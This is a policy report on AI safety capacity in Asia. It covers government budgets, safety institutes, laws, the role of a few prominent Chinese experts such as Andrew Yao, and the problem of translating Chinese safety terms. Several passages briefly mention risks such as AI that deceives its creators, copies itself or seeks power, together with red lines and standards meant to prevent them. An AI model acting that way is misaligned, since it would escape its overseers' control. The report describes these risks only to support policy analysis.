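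The government spends far more on building AI than on making it safe. For 2027, the science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won (about $22 million) on safety and trust, a 224-fold difference (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth* found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 directly addressed harmful effects. Together they cost 1.4 billion won (about $1 million) out of 9.9 trillion. One is a platform for reporting problems such as false answers and criminal misuse, and the other gathers evidence on social risks. This count makes safety look even smaller, but it covers only projects that directly mention harmful effects, so it may leave out projects on AI safety and reliability, which are the most likely to concern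 frontier AI risk. A science ministry official drew the same distinction when discussing the 2027 budget proposal, which has more projects if those on safety and reliability are included.

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. Much of it concerns "high-impact" uses of AI, such as those in healthcare or hiring, and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so this requirement applies only to the largest models.

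Some lawmakers want the Act to deal with severe risks more directly. Nine amendments appeared in about six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies limit an AI agent's permissions in advance. Most of the others covered everyday matters such as training data, labels and the use of AI in managing workers.

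Parliament's wider record is similar. By 19 October 2026, members had proposed 477 bills that mentioned AI since the current assembly began in 2024. OhmyNews reports a breakdown of 274 of them: only 15 were mainly about safety and trust, 102 were meant to prevent misuse, and 157 promoted AI or its use in industry. The misuse category may include some cyber and weapons risks as well as deepfakes.

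The government's plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), doesn't give safety its own heading either. Its 12 strategic areas include computing infrastructure, talent, regulatory reform and defence, and it aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. In November 2026, the committee behind the plan set up a task force on "superintelligence" and asked it for ten additions to the plan by June 2027. The task force may give frontier AI risk more prominence, or it may focus mostly on how South Korea can compete.

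Kim Hyun, a lawmaker who works on AI policy, told OhmyNews that she sympathised with calls to slow down AI development but thought they applied to companies already at the frontier. She said South Korea was still building its own models and had to acquire the skills first. She also thought that companies should solve the problem of loss of control, while education could protect people from fraud and disinformation. If many colleagues agree with her, South Korea will probably build its models before it has enough people to test them.

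At least one Korean developer has done some governance work itself. Naver, which builds its own large language models, published a safety framework in 2024 that covers loss of control as well as misuse. The institute would need more evaluators to check whether companies keep the promises they make in such frameworks.

The Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* that 30 people took part over two days. The Korean side presented its ways of attacking models that handle images as well as text. Sharing methods can save two small institutes time, but it doesn't give them more evaluators.

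### Singapore

Singapore made an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. The centre already studied how to make technology trustworthy. The government had announced S$50 million for it in 2022, two years before the centre took on this role, so the sum is not a budget for AI safety alone.

The Japanese Cabinet Office groups Singapore with Canada and South Korea as countries that produce practical guidance and rely on the research community. It puts Britain and the United States in a different group, where the state builds its own capacity to test models. Singapore and Britain divided the work in a way that fits that description when several institutes tested AI agents together in 2025. Singapore's institute led the tests for data leaks and fraud, and Britain's led the tests for cyberattacks.

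Singapore has no general AI law and relies on voluntary frameworks. The latest, from January 2026, covers AI agents. This framework advises companies to limit what an agent can do, decide which actions need a person's approval, and make someone responsible for the result. TC260 gives similar advice in China.

Singapore's best-known contribution on severe risks is the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025. It came out of a conference in April, where more than 100 people from 11 countries, including China and the United States, discussed which technical problems needed work. The contributors sorted the problems into three groups:

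- assessing risks, for example by measuring dangerous capabilities
- developing systems that do what their designers intend
- controlling systems after release, by monitoring them and being able to intervene

The Singapore Consensus discusses loss of control throughout. It is a non-binding list of research questions, but researchers from rival countries agreed in some detail on what to study. Most of the contributors work outside Singapore, so it is better evidence that Singapore can bring researchers together than that it has a large field of its own. Concordia AI's office there also suggests that the city is a convenient place for Chinese and foreign experts to meet.

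### India

India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. The announcement didn't mention the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, but the government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. The guidelines also recommend against a separate AI law for now, and make the institute responsible for safety research, testing and advice.

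The Indian government has mostly funded work on problems other than severe risks. The IndiaAI Mission's first safety projects covered subjects such as bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions, and removing learned data from a model. A later round added deepfake detection. Some of these methods could also help with severe risks. For example, a technique for removing personal data from a model might also work for removing information on how to culture a virus, but somebody would have to adapt and test it for that purpose.

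The mission's original budget, approved in March 2024, was 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion). It allocated 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million), or 0.2%, to safe and trusted AI. That share is about half the ratio of safety spending to performance and infrastructure spending in the South Korean science ministry's plans. This was before the government in India announced the institute, so later safety budgets may be larger.

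For comparison, Japan's ministries requested 188.9 billion yen for AI in fiscal 2026. The Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について* lists 3.6 billion yen of this, or 2%, as funding for ensuring the proper use of AI. This category includes work on disinformation, so Japan's larger share doesn't show that it spends more on frontier AI risk.

J-AISI lists ten members of the international network, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore but not India. Indian researchers may therefore have fewer chances to learn how other governments test models. India has plenty of engineers who could learn, and a government that wanted some of them to work on severe risks would mainly have to pay for posts, computing and supervisors.

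### Which models can they test?

More staff would not give these institutes access to the newest American models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even Britain's institute has no legal power to demand access and depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, the British institute published a letter saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

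Britain has since obtained access to the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Britain's AI minister warned against assuming that such access is permanent when a country relies on someone else's technology, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If the institute with the largest budget and longest record can't count on keeping access, Japan's memorandum with Anthropic doesn't guarantee access either. The Liberal Democratic Party wants developers around the world to ask Japan's institute to test their models before release. Whether they do depends more on the developers and on Washington than on how many people the institute hires.

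Open-weight models are a practical alternative, since no developer has to grant access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute in Seoul or Delhi with computers and a few specialists could therefore study fairly recent dangers. It would miss the newest closed models and have little chance of preventing a release, since the public could already download the models it was testing.

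South Korea and India are also funding their own models, and can make testing a condition of the funding. Those models may be less dangerous than the leading American and Chinese models for some time, but working with their developers would be good practice for a new testing team.

### Southeast Asia, Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024 for organisations that design or use AI. The guide borrows heavily from Singapore's framework. It sets out seven principles for organisations to follow, including transparency, fairness, safety and accountability. It also recommends that companies give someone internal responsibility for AI, and decide how closely people need to supervise each system based on how likely and how severe the harm could be.

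This advice suits a bank that wants to approve loans with AI, but it is less useful to a developer who needs to know whether a general-purpose model could help with an attack. In 2025 ASEAN added a guide on generative AI. The main risks it lists are false answers, deepfakes and fraud, breaches of copyright and privacy, bias, and malicious use (mostly scams and malware). ASEAN's leaders also backed plans for a regional AI safety network, based in Malaysia. The network could give members access to expertise that none of them has alone, though it will have little to share if its members have few specialists.

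National laws have moved faster than the guides. Vietnam passed a comprehensive AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. It sorts systems by risk and puts the strictest duties on those that could seriously harm people's lives, health or rights. Taiwan also passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025, which sets principles and requires the government to develop a way of classifying risks. Taiwan's digital ministry already had a centre that evaluates AI products, including language models.

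Other governments were still relying on softer measures when Vietnam and Taiwan passed their laws. Malaysia had opened a national AI office and was preparing a bill. Thailand had consulted the public on principles for a bill, and members of the Philippine Congress had proposed several. Indonesia had a 2023 ethics circular and a draft national roadmap. Pakistan had adopted an AI policy in July 2025 that focuses on training, innovation funding and infrastructure, and Bangladesh had published a draft policy.

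These measures show what legislators chose to address, but they are a poor guide to who works on frontier AI risk. A biosecurity laboratory in Thailand or a cyber team in Taiwan may study it even if no AI law mentions them. Much of this work would also appear in Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Urdu, Bengali or Chinese, so a search in English won't find it. Indonesia and the Philippines have seats on the panel of the International AI Safety Report, but that doesn't show how many people in either country do this work.

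People in these countries have also taken part in tests organised elsewhere. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator recruited testers from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models. The testers found stereotypes in local languages as well as in English. If the organisers had asked them to, and had provided specialists to judge the answers, the same testers could have checked whether the models gave dangerous instructions in Thai or Vietnamese, which a model's safeguards may handle less well.

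### Non-profits and universities

Three nongovernmental groups work across much of the field. AI Safety Asia trains officials and connects policy experts in the region. The Singapore AI Safety Hub offers working space, events and courses for people who want to enter the field. Researchers in Japan founded the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) in 2023 to promote research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. It has also helped run conferences in Tokyo.

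Such groups mostly bring people into the field and connect them, so their staff numbers understate what they do. Someone who takes a course in Singapore and then joins a ministry in Jakarta adds to the region's capacity without joining the Hub's staff. But a student who attends a conference in Tokyo and then takes a job in London or San Francisco makes the Asian field look more active without adding to it. To measure the effect, a funder would need to know where participants work a year or two later.

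Universities and state laboratories probably employ more of the relevant researchers than the non-profits do, so a list of AI safety organisations will miss many of them, as in China. Japan's AI safety institute has agreements with RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics and two other national research bodies. South Korea's institute leads a consortium of outside institutions. The consortium's members supplied local examples for the Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the institute released in March 2026 (인공지능안전연구소, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개*, 2026).

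### Short of people, money or attention?

The shortages differ by country. Japan has recently gained funding and political support, and now mainly lacks people who can test advanced models. A foreign donor could achieve little by giving more money to an institute that has 8.8 billion yen to spend. Lending it experienced evaluators, or training young Japanese researchers to do this work, would address the staff shortage.

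South Korea has too few AI evaluators and too little funding for them. The government could easily afford more, since 100 well-paid specialists would cost a tiny fraction of its AI budget of nearly 10 trillion won, but it has chosen to put capability first. Lawmakers such as Lee are already trying to change that, and someone who can give them good evidence may achieve more than one additional researcher would.

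Singapore has money, capable institutions and good relations with both Chinese and Western experts. Most of its effort goes into making AI trustworthy for business, and its small population limits how many specialists it can produce. India has far more technical talent but has spent very little of its AI budget on safety, and little of that on severe risks. Vietnam and Taiwan have written general AI laws, and carrying them out will occupy many of the people who might otherwise look at frontier AI risk.

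China has much more capacity than any of these countries because it has state laboratories, advanced developers and a powerful regulator. It mainly lacks independent funding and legal requirements that address severe risks. Japan and South Korea have fewer people who can test advanced models and fewer domestic ones to test. The rest of Asia is therefore probably more neglected than China, measured by the number of people working on frontier AI risk.

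The shortages outside China are also easier to see. Japan's Cabinet Office published a list of its own institute's failings, and a South Korean lawmaker disclosed the number of evaluators. Chinese institutions rarely publish anything as frank about themselves. A donor or job-seeker can learn what Japan and South Korea need from translated government papers, but information about China's needs usually comes from people who know the institutions personally.

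## How much depends on individual experts?

Foreigners who want to know what is happening inside Chinese institutions often talk to the same few people. Singer and colleagues profiled four of them in their study of CnAISDA: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the public-policy scholar Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying and the AI researcher Zeng Yi. The study describes such people as policy entrepreneurs, who use their standing and contacts to bring ideas into government policy.

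### Four people and their posts

All four have signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. The IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists the signatories of each of the first four statements. Yao also signed the fifth, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

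| Person | Posts | Advisory roles and standing in China | International statements and panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences; dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Among CnAISDA's leaders; China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing; received a public letter of praise from Xi | Co-founded IDAIS and signed all five statements; co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks |
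| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance; dean of its Schwarzman College as of 2025 | Outside adviser to the State Council; chaired an AI advisory committee for the science ministry; among CnAISDA's leaders | Signed three of the first four IDAIS statements; co-wrote the *Science* article; sat on the expert committee for the Singapore Consensus |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice minister of foreign affairs; CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, though its website didn't mention her in 2025 | Signed three of the first four IDAIS statements; led work on a set of AI principles in 2019 |
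| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; founding director of the Center for Long-term AI | Member of a national committee on AI governance; among CnAISDA's leaders | Signed three of the first four IDAIS statements; sat on the UN's advisory body on AI; briefed the UN Security Council |

Three of the four work at Tsinghua. The committee that Xue chaired and the one Zeng sits on appear to be the same body under two English translations of its name.

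Zeng's roles also affect the headcounts. Of the four Chinese organisations in McAleese's non-technical table, he founded one, the Center for Long-term AI, and heads another, the Beijing institute. Together they have 17 of the 35 full-time equivalents. He also helps lead CnAISDA, so Concordia AI is the only one of the four that he neither founded nor helps lead. The Center and the Beijing institute may share staff, in which case the count includes some people twice.

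Zeng runs about half of the organisations that an outsider found by searching in English. That list misses most university and laboratory groups, so it doesn't show that he runs half of the Chinese field. But a foreign donor who relied on it could think they were choosing between several independent organisations when they were mostly choosing between Zeng's.

### From a university to an official text

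A professor at a Chinese state university can meet foreign researchers and publish on loss of control without committing the government to anything. Ministries put some of these professors on advisory committees. Academics often advise senior party leaders, and Singer and colleagues describe this as one of the main ways policy ideas reach the government. If officials like an idea, a ministry may put it in a document under its own name.

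Xue's work on human control went through most of these stages. He runs a policy institute, and in 2021 the committee he chaired published ethical norms for AI that included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Xi used almost the same words at WAIC in July 2026. Advice to leaders is private, so outsiders can't tell how much Xue influenced Xi's wording. The idea also wasn't Xue's alone, since Fu's 2019 principles already said that AI should be controllable.

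Similar wording in expert proposals and official documents can easily mislead. In March 2024, scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing proposed a ban on developing AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They presented these "red lines" to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the organisers say the officials were enthusiastic. Six months later, the standards committee TC260 published its first framework, which warned of AI that copies itself and seeks power.

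Ng describes a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, a month before the scientists met. It already advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication, self-modification, and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical weapons. TC260 evidently knew these ideas before the meeting, perhaps from some of the same people.

TC260 dropped that advice when it turned the document into a draft national standard in May 2024, and AI Safety in China found that the final version of April 2025 didn't restore it. The final standard is officially only recommended, but companies have to show that they follow it when they register a chatbot. Whoever got frontier AI risk into the advisory document failed to keep it in the standard. Nobody has said publicly who removed it or why.

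### The founding of CnAISDA

A few experts brought the idea for CnAISDA home from abroad. China sent a delegation of academics, led by a vice minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit in November 2023, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, and some of China's leading AI thinkers increasingly wanted a Chinese counterpart.

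There was little public sign of an AI safety institute in China until June 2024. That month Max Tegmark, an American physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, raised the subject at a conference run by BAAI, a Beijing laboratory, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety. An official in Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, that this required research on "frontier safety technology". Supporters of an institute could now say they were carrying out party policy.

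Several groups wanted to be China's AI safety institute (AISI). Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, a Shanghai group launched in July, and Zeng's Beijing institute followed in September. In a United Nations speech that month, he showed a slide that listed a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of an AISI. An anonymous website with the corresponding Chinese name also appeared.

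China still had no official AI safety institute (AISI) in November 2024, when the international network of AISIs held its first meeting in San Francisco. It wasn't among the ten founding members, although some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. Observers wondered whether Chinese bureaucracy had caused the delay, whether the organisers wanted only like-minded countries, or whether Beijing feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina couldn't say which, but thought the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason for China's absence.

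CnAISDA was launched in Paris on 11 February 2025, 15 months after the Bletchley summit. Its website listed eight institutions and ten experts but no director. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch, and both men were on the programme. Fu introduced the new body in a newspaper article. The network left out Zeng's Beijing institute but included his employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The network's Chinese name also matches the one on Zeng's slide. It looks like a compromise that gave most of the rivals something.

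The government's role has become clearer since the launch. Fu wrote only that the network had government support, but an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, later confirmed this publicly, according to AI Frontiers. The experts created the body they wanted. But it mainly represents China abroad, so supporting it required little of the government and nothing of Chinese developers. The experts' influence on a rule that would delay a Chinese model is untested.

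### Three drafts of an AI law

After the State Council said in 2023 that it was preparing an AI law, two groups of legal scholars published their own drafts for the government to adopt. One group formed around Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), and the other around Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. Ng found provisions relevant to frontier safety in both drafts. Both also set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exempted some open-source AI.

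The government then became less keen on a national AI law. By October 2024 a senior official at the National People's Congress, China's legislature, had suggested using existing rules flexibly and trying out policies locally before passing one. The State Council had mentioned a draft AI law in its annual plans for 2023 and 2024, but in its May 2025 plan it left the draft out and promised only "legislative work" for AI's healthy development.

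Zhang responded in two state newspapers that the plan was changing, not stalling. AI Safety in China summarises her proposal as starting with small, targeted rules, adding AI clauses to other laws as they come up for revision, and eventually passing a comprehensive law. The road-traffic law, for example, could cover assisted driving. She may have been describing government thinking accurately, or trying to keep her project alive by presenting it in terms officials could accept. Either way, she could argue her case in the *People's Daily*, and few Western law professors have a comparable government outlet.

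A third group, at Nanjing University, published its draft in April 2026. The lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law and three separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The group's draft of the basic law is 13 pages, compared with about 30 for each of the earlier drafts. It would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and treat AI in courts, hospitals and critical infrastructure as high-risk. Loss of human control appears in neither list in the summary by AI Safety in China. Chen's statute on risk might cover it, but would have to follow later.

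None of the three is an official bill. The month the Nanjing draft came out, two articles in state media argued against a single AI law, one calling conditions "not ripe" and the other calling such a law "not advisable". If the government changes its mind, officials could still copy clauses from any of the drafts. For now, the drafts mostly show that legal scholars can get public attention for a proposal without getting it adopted.

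They also show that China has AI governance experts beyond those foreigners usually meet. None of the three lead drafters signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. Someone who knows only the four people in the table would have missed most of the debate on what an AI law should contain.

### The same voices abroad

Yao founded IDAIS with three others: Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the meetings. Each produces a statement:

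- near Oxford in October 2023, a call for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance
- in Beijing in March 2024, the red lines
- in Venice in September 2024, a proposal for emergency agreements between countries, proof from developers that their systems are safe, and research on checking such claims
- in Shanghai in July 2025, a response to AI deception, including tests before and after release and red lines that an international body could verify
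- in London in April 2026, measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse

The Venice statement called AI safety a "global public good". A paper by several Chinese institutions, with Xue as lead drafter, had used the same idea two months earlier, so influence doesn't run only from West to East.

Twenty-five people at Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four statements. Six of them signed three or more: the four in the table, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI. Those six account for nearly half of the Chinese signatures.

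This repetition can make Chinese concern look broader than it is. Yao and Xue took part in the *Science* article, the IDAIS statements and the launch of CnAISDA, so these are not separate pieces of evidence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by an American non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, also cites Yao, Xue and Zeng as CnAISDA leaders who have warned that superhuman AI could be deadly. Their warnings are real, and Yao's go further than most Western ones. He told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". But these are the views of three eminent people, and we can infer much less from them about the officials and company managers who would have to act.

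### Whom do they speak for?

It's often unclear whether these experts are giving their own opinion or the government's. In her article on CnAISDA, Fu, a former vice minister, called for the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source AI against Bengio, who has warned that releasing very capable models openly could be catastrophic. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. Her argument is reasonable, and also convenient for China, whose companies are among the leading developers of open models. A foreign diplomat can't know whether she would be free to say the opposite.

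Yao, however, has signed a demand that would be awkward for Chinese companies. The full London statement, printed in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls for governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. It calls for a legal agreement to back this, not just voluntary promises. According to the statement, delays matter particularly for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. China has no such rule, so Yao was probably speaking for himself, although he could hardly have done so if the government strongly objected.

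The ambiguity is useful because an expert can float an idea abroad, and Beijing can adopt it or ignore it without embarrassment. But foreign governments can't rely on what they hear. If Yao and Xue agree to a red line at a private meeting, nobody has promised that a Chinese laboratory will respect it. CnAISDA doesn't solve this problem. Even its name varies with the audience, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

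### If one of them retired

Yao was born in 1946 and Fu in 1953, so some of these channels may not last much longer. Tsinghua can replace Yao as dean, but his successor won't have a Turing Award or a letter from Xi. Much of what Fu brings comes from her foreign ministry career, which a younger scholar can't acquire by taking over her centre.

A fall from political favour could close a channel more suddenly. There's no sign that this has happened to any of the four, but their position depends on the party's tolerance, and their many foreign contacts could become a liability if relations with the United States worsened. Colleagues might then avoid the subject too, at least for a while. A Western scientist who lost a government post could keep campaigning in public or advise the opposition, but neither is an option in China.

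Zeng's recent career suggests that an expert who loses influence in one body can keep working through another. The new network left out his institute, and he didn't sign the Shanghai statement in 2025. Yet by March 2026 he was co-chairing the World Internet Conference's committee on AI and helping to lead its safety programme. World Internet Conference (2026) reports that he chaired a meeting of committee members and more than 50 experts about a planned report on the risks and governance of frontier AI. People from BAAI and CAICT, which both belong to CnAISDA, had contributed to the programme's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Working through separate bodies does lead to some duplication, and a small field has little effort to spare.

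### Access and successors

Reliance on a few people also has advantages. At the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements directly to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Few Western safety researchers have chaired an advisory committee for a ministry or received a letter from their head of state. Xue is already one of the people the State Council asks for advice, so persuading him of a good idea may influence policy more than many papers by people whom officials don't know. For someone who wants to influence Chinese policy, the fact that others have already talked to these experts is a poor reason to avoid them.

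Other people are also taking over some of the work. Eight of the 15 signatories from Chinese institutions in Shanghai had not signed an earlier statement. They included two people from CAICT, two from Fudan University, a co-founder of StepFun, and Concordia AI's chief executive. CAICT runs the national safety benchmark and StepFun builds models, so the signatories from those two organizations are closer to the practical decisions than a university dean is. Their signatures don't show how much time they spend on the subject.

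The technical work depends much less on the four famous experts. AI Safety in China regularly covers papers from computer scientist Yang Min's team at Fudan, including one on a tool that automatically builds test environments for AI agents. Tianjin University has published a system that detects an agent's mistakes during a task and helps the agent recover. Even at CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026, where Yao and Xue both spoke, less famous colleagues gave the talks on benchmarks and company safety standards. Concordia AI, which has no government funding, has also joined TC260's new safety working group, where standards are drafted.

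New AI governance centres sometimes fill their top positions with people who are already prominent. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, for example, has an international advisory board co-chaired by Zhao Houlin, who used to run the UN's telecommunications agency, and Nicholas Dirks, a former chancellor of Berkeley. Their involvement may help the centre's reputation, but the field will become less dependent on individuals only if such centres give researchers in their thirties long-term jobs and let them brief officials themselves.

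The same prominent names seem to recur among Western signatories of AI safety statements at least as often as among Chinese ones. Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all of the first four IDAIS statements, as Yao did. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio also head the list of signatories to the 2023 statement on extinction risk published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

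The West depends less on Bengio than China does on Yao. If Bengio retired, the West would lose its best-known advocate but keep most of its routes into policy. More than 100 experts contributed to his report, Britain's AI Security Institute has a large staff, and an unknown researcher in Washington can publish an attack on government policy that a senator might read. China has capable researchers who could replace Yao in the laboratory, but fewer who could get a meeting with a minister.

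### The rest of Asia

There is no comparable evidence that Japan, South Korea or India relies on a few individuals in this way. Nobody from an institution in those countries signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, but that may only be because the organisers concentrated on China and the West. The institute directors Akiko Murakami in Japan and Kim Myuhng-joo in South Korea often speak for the field, but each heads an official body with a defined task, and the government can appoint a successor.

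Singapore comes closest to the Chinese pattern. Kwok-Yan Lam directs the university centre that serves as the country's AI safety institute, is a professor and associate vice president at Nanyang Technological University, and signed the Beijing and Venice statements. It isn't surprising that one person holds several posts in such a small country. An official from the media and technology regulator also signed the Venice statement, so Lam isn't the only contact.

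These countries depend more on little-known specialists. South Korea's institute would lose a sixth of its testing staff if one evaluator left for a company, and Japan's will lose expertise whenever officials on loan return to their ministries.

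## What language and access barriers are there?

Some barriers stop people in Asia from working on AI governance, and others stop outsiders from seeing the work they do. If a foundation can't legally pay a researcher in Beijing, the work may not happen. If the researcher has a job but publishes only in Chinese, most foreigners miss the work, so the field looks smaller to them than it is.

### One word for safety and security

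The Chinese word *anquan* covers protection from accidents, from attackers and from threats to the state. A Chinese engineer can use it for a brake that works, a server that hackers can't enter, or a chatbot that avoids forbidden political subjects. An English translator usually has to choose between "safety" and "security". In English-language AI policy, "safety" suggests systems that behave as their designers intended, and "security" suggests hackers and spies. Neither English word suggests censorship, which *anquan* often includes.

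The national standard that companies follow when they register a chatbot is an example. *Anquan* appears twice in its Chinese title, the first time as part of the word for cybersecurity. The standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses "Basic Safety Requirements" instead. CSET's translators explain in a note that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, about an earlier draft, keeps "security" but specifies that it means content security.

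Most of the rules that CSET translated concern the data used to train a model and the answers it produces. For instance, a developer can't use a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard also has some rules on hacking, which someone who reads "security requirements" will expect. Developers must audit their code for vulnerabilities and regularly check their models for hidden backdoors. But the standard doesn't require tests for dangerous capabilities, which someone who reads "safety requirements" may expect.

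At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must also be free of all 31 listed risks. A model could fail on 100 of 1,000 sampled answers and still meet this requirement. That threshold may be sensible for insults or false advertising, but it would make no sense for instructions on making a pathogen, where one usable answer in 1,000 could cause a disaster.

Even one organisation can translate the word in different ways. CSET called a draft standard on training data "Safety Specifications" and the final version "Security Specifications", so an English search for one title would miss the other. The summary that comes with the draft, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, is more helpful than either title because it explains that the drafters' definition includes physical safety, preventing disinformation, and censoring criticism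 of Communist Party rule.

Some writers avoid choosing between "safety" and "security" by using both words. The 17 companies that signed the industry's commitments in December 2024 used "AI safety and security" in the English version, according to the China Media Project, although the Chinese has only *anquan*. Jeffrey Ding writes "safety/security" in ChinAI. Using both words is more accurate, but readers must still work out which meaning applies to each clause.

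The ambiguity can therefore make a count of Chinese work too high or too low. If translators write "safety", a foreign reader may mistake a rule about political speech for work on frontier AI risk. If they write "security", a search for "AI safety" may miss a document that discusses loss of control.

### Translation runs mostly one way

According to 80,000 Hours, Ding has pointed out that Chinese translators quickly pick up AI news from Western outlets, but that Chinese news rarely gets the same treatment in English. Many Chinese specialists don't need the translations. The 2025 safety report from CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, cites a working paper on chatbot attacks from a German research centre and Stanford University's annual AI Index. Ding follows Chinese AI policy for a living, but wrote in ChinAI that he had learned a lot from the report's account of recent events.

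Language is thus a small barrier to doing research in China and a large one to seeing it from abroad. Four projects do much of the work of making it visible in English:

- ChinAI, Ding's newsletter, translates Chinese reports and articles, sometimes after readers vote on which one they want. It is still active, but Ding can't translate everything. His issue on the CAICT report covered the first half of a slide version, and he asked for volunteers to translate the full text.
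- CSET publishes complete translations of Chinese standards, plans and other official documents. It was still doing so in May 2026.
- DigiChina, at Stanford, combines translations with commentary by several experts. It published a study of CnAISDA in 2025, but it is harder to tell how active it has been since.
- AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, mostly summarises. It covers policy, technical papers and international meetings, with more attention to frontier AI risk than the others, and was still appearing in October 2026.

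CSET's translations have sometimes come out long after the originals. CSET took four weeks to translate the first draft of the chatbot requirements, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), and five weeks to translate the version that the standards committee TC260 adopted as a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It took 11 months to translate the final national standard, and 15 months to translate a set of government guidelines included in *Translation Snapshot*, its guide to its translations of AI standards.

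| Chinese document | Published online | CSET translation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the chatbot requirements | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 4 weeks |
| TC260 technical document | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Guidelines for the system of AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 15 months |
| Final national standard | 30 June 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 11 months |

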